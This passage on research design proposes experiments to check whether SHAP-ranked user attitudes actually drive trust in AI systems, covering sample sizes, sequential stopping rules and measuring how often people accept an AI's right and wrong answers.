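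A SHAP ranking may hardly be necessary when an experiment can use descriptions of AI systems. Bracic and colleagues tested six features at once, and every respondent contributed to the estimate for each feature, so adding another requires few extra respondents. A ranking is more useful when participants have to work with a real system, because each version needs many people. If the share of wrong answers that people accept has a standard deviation of 25 points, a researcher needs about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change.

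Researchers can collect fewer responses by stopping an experiment early, but checking ordinary p-values every day and stopping when one looks good produces too many false positives. Molitor and colleagues developed tests for conjoint experiments that remain valid however often researchers check the results. In common settings, these tests often allowed data collection to stop early, and the average reduction in sample size frequently exceeded 25%.

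Each experiment should measure the attitude it aims to change, a few related attitudes, trust, and how often people accept the AI's right and wrong answers. If the attitude changes but trust doesn't, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect, the attitude is a weaker cause of trust than its SHAP rank suggested. If trust rises but acceptance of wrong answers increases by more than acceptance of right ones, counted in answers, the change isn't worth making, at least for a system with that level of accuracy.

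Testing a few attitudes from the bottom of the ranking would also be useful. If changing these raises trust as often as changing the attitudes at the top, the ranking was no better than picking attitudes at random. Five experiments on attitudes from each end of the ranking could detect only a large difference, but researchers could combine the results from several surveys.
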